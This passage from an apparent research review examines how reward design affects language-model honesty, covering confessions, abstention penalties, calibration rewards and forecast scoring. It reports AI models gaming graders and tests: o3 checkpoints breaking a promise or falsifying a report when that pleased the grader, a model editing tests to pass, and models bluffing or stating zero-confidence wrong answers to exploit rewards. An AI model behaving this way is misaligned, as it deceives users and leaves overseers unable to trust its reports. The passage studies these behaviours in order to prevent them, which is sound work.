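R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and R₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. A positive Δ means the model's style follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

This works only if the two parties disagree. In a preliminary version, the documents gave only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and switched to comprehensions.

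Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every test, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the original model's leaning and to weak training.

They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, Δ rose during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties in conflict. It changed comparatively little for other conflicts, such as those between users and the leadership. The increase was clear on short Python problems and weaker on longer exercises.

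Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Δ |
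|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty produced the large change, making it keep its word even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

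Training a model to game tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python problems, this version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. With the same kind of training, Kimi K2.5's average shift rose from 2 points to 15.

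Habit alone does not easily explain these results, because a fixed habit wouldn't change with the model's beliefs about the grader. The results are weaker evidence about everyday overselling, because none of the tests measured ordinary claims that a task was complete. The o3 checkpoints also came from a single run and were not the released model, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

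Ordinary use suggests that models don't pursue a grader's approval in every conversation. A model that did would waste much of its effort looking for hidden tests and answer keys, and would be far less useful than current models are. Models could still pursue approval mainly on tasks that resemble their training and fall back on habits elsewhere. Researchers could test this with the document method by teaching one copy of a model that graders reward the disclosure of unfinished work and another that graders penalize it, and then counting each copy's false reports on everyday tasks.

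### A separate reward for admissions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to change the training target. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession" that reports any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*.

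The confession's reward depends only on its honesty. In a follow-up that Willison (2026) quotes, members of the team compare confessions to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can report itself. The model receives the reward for the admission and keeps any reward from the original misbehaviour.

Suppose an agent has finished eight of ten parts of a task, and the grader notices a false claim of completion 30% of the time. If an undetected false claim scores 1 and a detected one scores 0, falsely claiming completion scores 0.7 on average. If admitting that two parts are unfinished scores 0.5, training favours the false claim. The grader would have to catch more than half of the false claims to reverse this.

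If the model confesses separately, what it admits no longer affects the reward for its main answer. Suppose the same grader reads the confession and again misses 70% of false denials, but recognizes 95% of true admissions. Denying the gap earns 0.7 on average and admitting it earns 0.95, so a grader too weak to discourage overselling in the main answer can still encourage honesty in the confession. In general, admitting a gap earns more reward than denying it if the grader is more likely to credit a true admission than a false denial. This should often hold, because the grader can use an admission to find the gap.

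Greenblatt's experience fits this reasoning. His agents sometimes output the required completion sentence when it was false, but they usually told the truth when he asked whether they had followed all the instructions. The completion sentence let an agent stop working, while his question came after it had stopped. Users can therefore get some of the benefit without new training by asking an agent directly, once it stops, whether it followed the instructions.

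The method depends on the model recognizing what it did wrong. An agent that has wrongly concluded that it succeeded, or has inherited a misleading write-up, has identified no error to report. The grader also has to check that admissions are true, since a model rewarded for every admission could learn to report faults that didn't exist.

Confessions also don't remove the incentive to cut corners or write a misleading summary, because the model keeps its original reward. They help only if the user or a monitoring system reads and acts on them. Using them to lower the reward for the main answer would again give the model a reason to hide its mistakes.

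Højmark and colleagues found that the late o3 checkpoint kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and broke it when it believed otherwise. A model like that could learn to be honest in confessions, where it expects a reward for honesty, and still oversell its work in ordinary reports. To find out whether the honesty carries over, developers would have to compare the model's ordinary reports, as well as its confessions, before and after confession training.

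## Guesses, admissions of ignorance and forecasts: scoring rules as training rewards

In OpenAI's experiment, a model could earn a reward for confessing a mistake. On most tests, by contrast, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model does better by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, for example, guessing a random date scores 1/365 on average rather than zero.

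Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so the tests can encourage guessing even when nobody trains on them. Verifier-based training usually applies the same rule directly, with a reward of 1 or 0.

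### Putting a price on wrong answers

Some human exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the rule in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

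p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

With a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstaining scores 0. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 by guessing under ordinary grading, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 under the penalty, so it should abstain. At 80% it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry.

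Kalai and colleagues show how ordinary grading can count against a model that makes fewer mistakes. They asked four models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA set. They also added a simple check: the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Correct / wrong / abstained | Without the check | With the check |
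|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Most people looking up facts would accept that tradeoff, but all four models would drop on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

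Telling the models about the penalty helped somewhat. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models were much too confident given the penalty and scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Confidence at each stage of training

GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, but that comparison couldn't show which later stage made calibration worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the Tülu 3 8B model's confidence at four stages, using 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%.

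| Tülu 3 8B | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors became nearly 14 times more common between the base model and the final one, partly because the model gave confident answers about four times as often. The share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated here from the other two columns, also roughly tripled. Both the frequency of confident answers and the share that were wrong rose at every stage, so no single stage accounts for the change.

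The measure may make the final figure look worse than it is. A geometric mean of 95% over three tokens, about the average length here, gives the whole answer a probability of only 0.95³, or 86%, so a perfectly calibrated model could be wrong on as many as 14% of its "confident" answers. The measure also depends on style. One Mistral checkpoint produced almost no confident errors after SFT because it answered in full sentences, whose ordinary words lower the average. Token probability also doesn't capture the uncertainty a user reads in an answer, since a model can give a high probability to every word of "I'm not certain, but I think it was Paris".

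Huang and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of five models and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors in the post-trained ones. However, their accuracy figures for these models conflict. In the main comparison, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after post-training, but in the breakdown by dataset, the post-trained version is more accurate than the base model on both question sets. Confidence changes in the same direction in both, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

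They blame part of the increase on the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, no matter how wide it gets. Their remedy stops rewarding the gap beyond a limit, which is lower when the starting model is uncertain. After one pass through the preference data, the limit reduced confident errors by only 2.4%. After eight passes, it reduced them by 35% and kept accuracy at 47.6%, while accuracy with ordinary DPO fell to 43.8%. The remedy therefore mainly helps developers who train for much longer than one pass.

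A model can learn to abstain only if it has some internal signal that distinguishes the questions it should decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a signal in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote anything, they compared the scores of two possible first tokens: the most likely one for an answer and the most likely one for an admission of ignorance. Given a random answerable question and a random unanswerable one, the scores favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time. They still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

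Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the few internal components that most affected this preference. The classifier was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding when to answer, so the models had information that they weren't using. The questions had no definite answer or came with a passage that left out the necessary facts. A question about an obscure birthday is different, because it looks normal and the model just lacks the knowledge to answer it.

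### Rewards for "I don't know"

The simplest way to use that information is to reward abstaining during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2p − 1 > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models, Granite 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

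| Reward for "I don't know" | Should answer above | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The thresholds explain most of this. The questions have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, and at r = −0.5 neither model could gain by abstaining. At r = 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether, which made it useless even though it made no errors. But abstaining was the better policy under this reward for a model that is right about half the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Answering everything would earn it roughly zero, while abstaining earns 0.3.

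Qwen did better because it could partly distinguish questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. At r = 0.3 it made 17 fewer errors per hundred questions than before training, but gave 17 fewer correct answers. Its average score under that reward rose from 0.40 to 0.50. For a user who values "I don't know" at 0, midway between a right and a wrong answer, both versions average 0.38. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

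Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to abstain, because it can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite answered "I don't know" on only 0.03% of its first attempts, and after training with r = −0.25 it never did. Jha and colleagues got more abstentions when they first fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", then trained it by reinforcement learning with r = −0.5. It then got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Before training, it had got 46% right and 54% wrong. Fine-tuning it to abstain on exactly the questions it had got wrong gave worse results, probably because about 60% of the examples were then abstentions.

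### When training teaches a model to bluff

An admission of ignorance needs no checking, so it is a safe way to get whatever reward is offered for it. Some dishonest claims are safe too. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is buggy or correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. No test can confirm the answer "correct", so training that rewards this answer will also reward it for every buggy program whose bug the tests miss.

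Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when training makes a model prefer the safe claim. Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a working counterexample, and p the rate at which the model's counterexamples work. On a buggy program, bluffing earns b for certain and an honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty should therefore survive if

pr/b > 1

One of their code models found a working counterexample 73.5% of the time. If the reward for a working counterexample is 1.2 times the reward for "correct", trying to find one earns an average of 0.88 for every 1 earned by bluffing, so training favours the bluff. The reward for a counterexample has to be at least 1.36 times as large before training favours honesty.

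They tested the rule on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing most of the time. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest, because p isn't fixed. While the checker rewards working counterexamples or proofs, the model gets better at producing them, and attempts can become worthwhile before bluffs have replaced them. On logic puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with a checker fell towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68–85% honest. Four control runs, which rewarded the honest verdict at random with the same initial average, all collapsed because getting better at the task brought no extra reward.

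Increasing the reward for honesty eventually backfires. With pr/b at 3, the two code models caught most of the buggy programs but recognized only 45% and 52% of the correct ones, down from 80% and 74% before training. They had learned to favor the verdict "buggy" in general. Each code result comes from a single run of a small model, so the exact ratios may not hold for larger models.

The same arithmetic limits the penalty for wrong answers. Here the safe claim is "I don't know", and collapse means claiming ignorance when the model could have answered. The model in the mathematics experiment got 70% of its answers right before training, so answering stops being worthwhile on average once the penalty for a mistake exceeds 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3 points. With a penalty of about 9 (a threshold of 90%), two runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of new problems. It could presumably have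 solved some of those with more than 90% reliability, but learning to abstain on one problem also made it more likely to abstain on others. With a penalty of about 3 (a threshold of 75%), the model kept answering in the only run.

A developer who wants a cautious model may therefore have to improve its accuracy before imposing a high threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on harder logic puzzles, though not on abstention. They first rewarded models only for valid proofs, then switched to a reward that favoured bluffing in the original model. These models stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Without the first phase, honesty fell to 4–15% and recovered to at most 47%.

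### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model trained for one threshold suits only users who want that threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried to train a single model for all users by putting a random threshold in each prompt and applying the matching penalty. The model learned to abstain more overall, but it hardly adjusted to the threshold in the prompt and abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

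They then had the model always answer and state its confidence q. The reward averages what the model would have earned by answering at every threshold up to q and abstaining at every higher one. If all thresholds are equally likely, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². An answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. The user can choose a threshold afterwards and ignore any answer whose confidence is below it.

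Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had arrived at the same reward by another route. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), starts with the ordinary reward of 1 or 0 and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and that result. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true probability and lowers the reward otherwise. The first term grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

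The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
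|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward and a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, RLCR was about one point less accurate than the ordinary reward but almost eliminated the calibration error. On other datasets, it halved the base model's calibration error, whereas the ordinary reward increased it. The remaining gap between confidence and accuracy on those datasets averaged 21 points, which is still large for someone deciding whether to trust an answer about an unfamiliar subject.

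A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that the confidence is informative. A model that is right 62% of the time and says "62%" after every answer has no calibration error, but its user can't tell which answers to check. In random pairs of one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the model trained with RLCR gave the right answer higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained with the ordinary reward. Filtering its answers by confidence would still remove many correct ones along with the errors.

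Wu and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics, was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model can therefore become well calibrated without learning many more facts. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same squared penalty and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

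The balance between the two parts of the reward is delicate. If the reward is only the squared penalty, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in practice when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

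| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the squared penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward of an honest, calibrated answer to p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when p is below one half. If the model would get a question right 30% of the time, the expected reward is −0.12 for answering honestly and 0 for giving up. The model's accuracy accordingly fell by more than half on the hard questions and by about a sixth on the easy ones. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Such answers are well calibrated, so someone who looked only at calibration could mistake the change for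 progress.

A faulty reward doesn't always have this effect. With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell to zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another. Tan and colleagues don't yet know what determines whether a model discovers the shortcut, but they give conditions that rule out the incentive. Confidence must raise the reward for right answers and lower it for wrong ones, the true probability must be the best one to state, and a calibrated answer that is more likely to be right must earn more. At full strength, the logarithmic penalty common in statistics fails the last condition because it has no upper limit.

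### Forecasts scored by events

A forecast can be graded once the outcome is known. If a model gives probability f to an event, its Brier score is (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. RLCR uses the same squared penalty, except that o is 1 if the model's own answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a model says that a bill has a 70% chance of passing. It scores 0.09 if the bill passes and 0.49 if it fails. If 70% really is the best estimate from the available evidence, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% would give 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and saying 50% would also give 0.25. In general the expected score is

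(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

where p is the true probability. The forecaster controls only the first part, which is smallest when f equals p. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The second part can shrink only if the forecaster finds better evidence, which is what a developer would want training to encourage.

Squaring matters because a penalty equal to the distance between f and o would train the model to claim certainty about anything more likely than not. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, the average penalty would be 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

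The Brier score works alone as a reward for forecasts when the question is fixed, such as whether a bill will pass. It damaged the models in Tan and colleagues' experiment because they chose the answer that their confidence referred to, so they could choose one that was sure to be wrong and give it no confidence. A model asked who will win an election and how sure it is could likewise name a candidate with no chance, so the reward must also reward correct answers.

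Researchers have already trained language models this way. Tan and colleagues note that Turtel and colleagues (2025) applied outcome-based reinforcement learning to event forecasting, and that Murphy (2026) had an agent revise beliefs written in words as it went along.

The training algorithm can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) reported that GRPO, a common training method, causes overconfidence when outcomes involve chance. GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, and the standard version then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%, for an event whose true probability is 70%. Under a proper scoring rule, the 90% forecast scores slightly higher if the event happens and much lower if it doesn't, so the 70% forecast scores better on average. Dividing by the spread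 makes these two differences equal in size. The 90% forecast then comes out ahead 70% of the time and behind by the same amount 30% of the time, so training reinforces it. Tan and colleagues left this division out of their experiments.

Even with the right algorithm, single outcomes are a noisy measure of forecasting skill. In the same example with forecasts of 70% and 80%, the better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, while the difference on any one question typically varies by about 0.09. The advantage reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions, and real questions often aren't independent. A hundred questions about the seats in one election may all depend on the same national swing, and a model that happened to guess the swing correctly would look far more skilled than it is.

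Rewards for forecasts also come late. A forecast about next year's inflation can't be scored until next year, so training on new questions favours events that resolve within days or weeks, and skill at those may not carry over to slower ones. Developers can avoid the wait by using questions that have already been resolved, but then the outcome may be in the model's pretraining text or in a web page it finds while researching. If a model would score 0.21 without knowing any outcomes but already knows one in five, its average score falls to about 0.17 with no improvement in forecasting. Training on those questions also rewards the model for stating near-certainty, a habit it may carry over to questions whose answers it can't recall or look up.

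Restricting the set to events after the model's training data ends, and blocking later web pages, removes most of this leakage. But the restriction leaves fewer questions, and some of those become unusable when a new base model is trained on more recent text.
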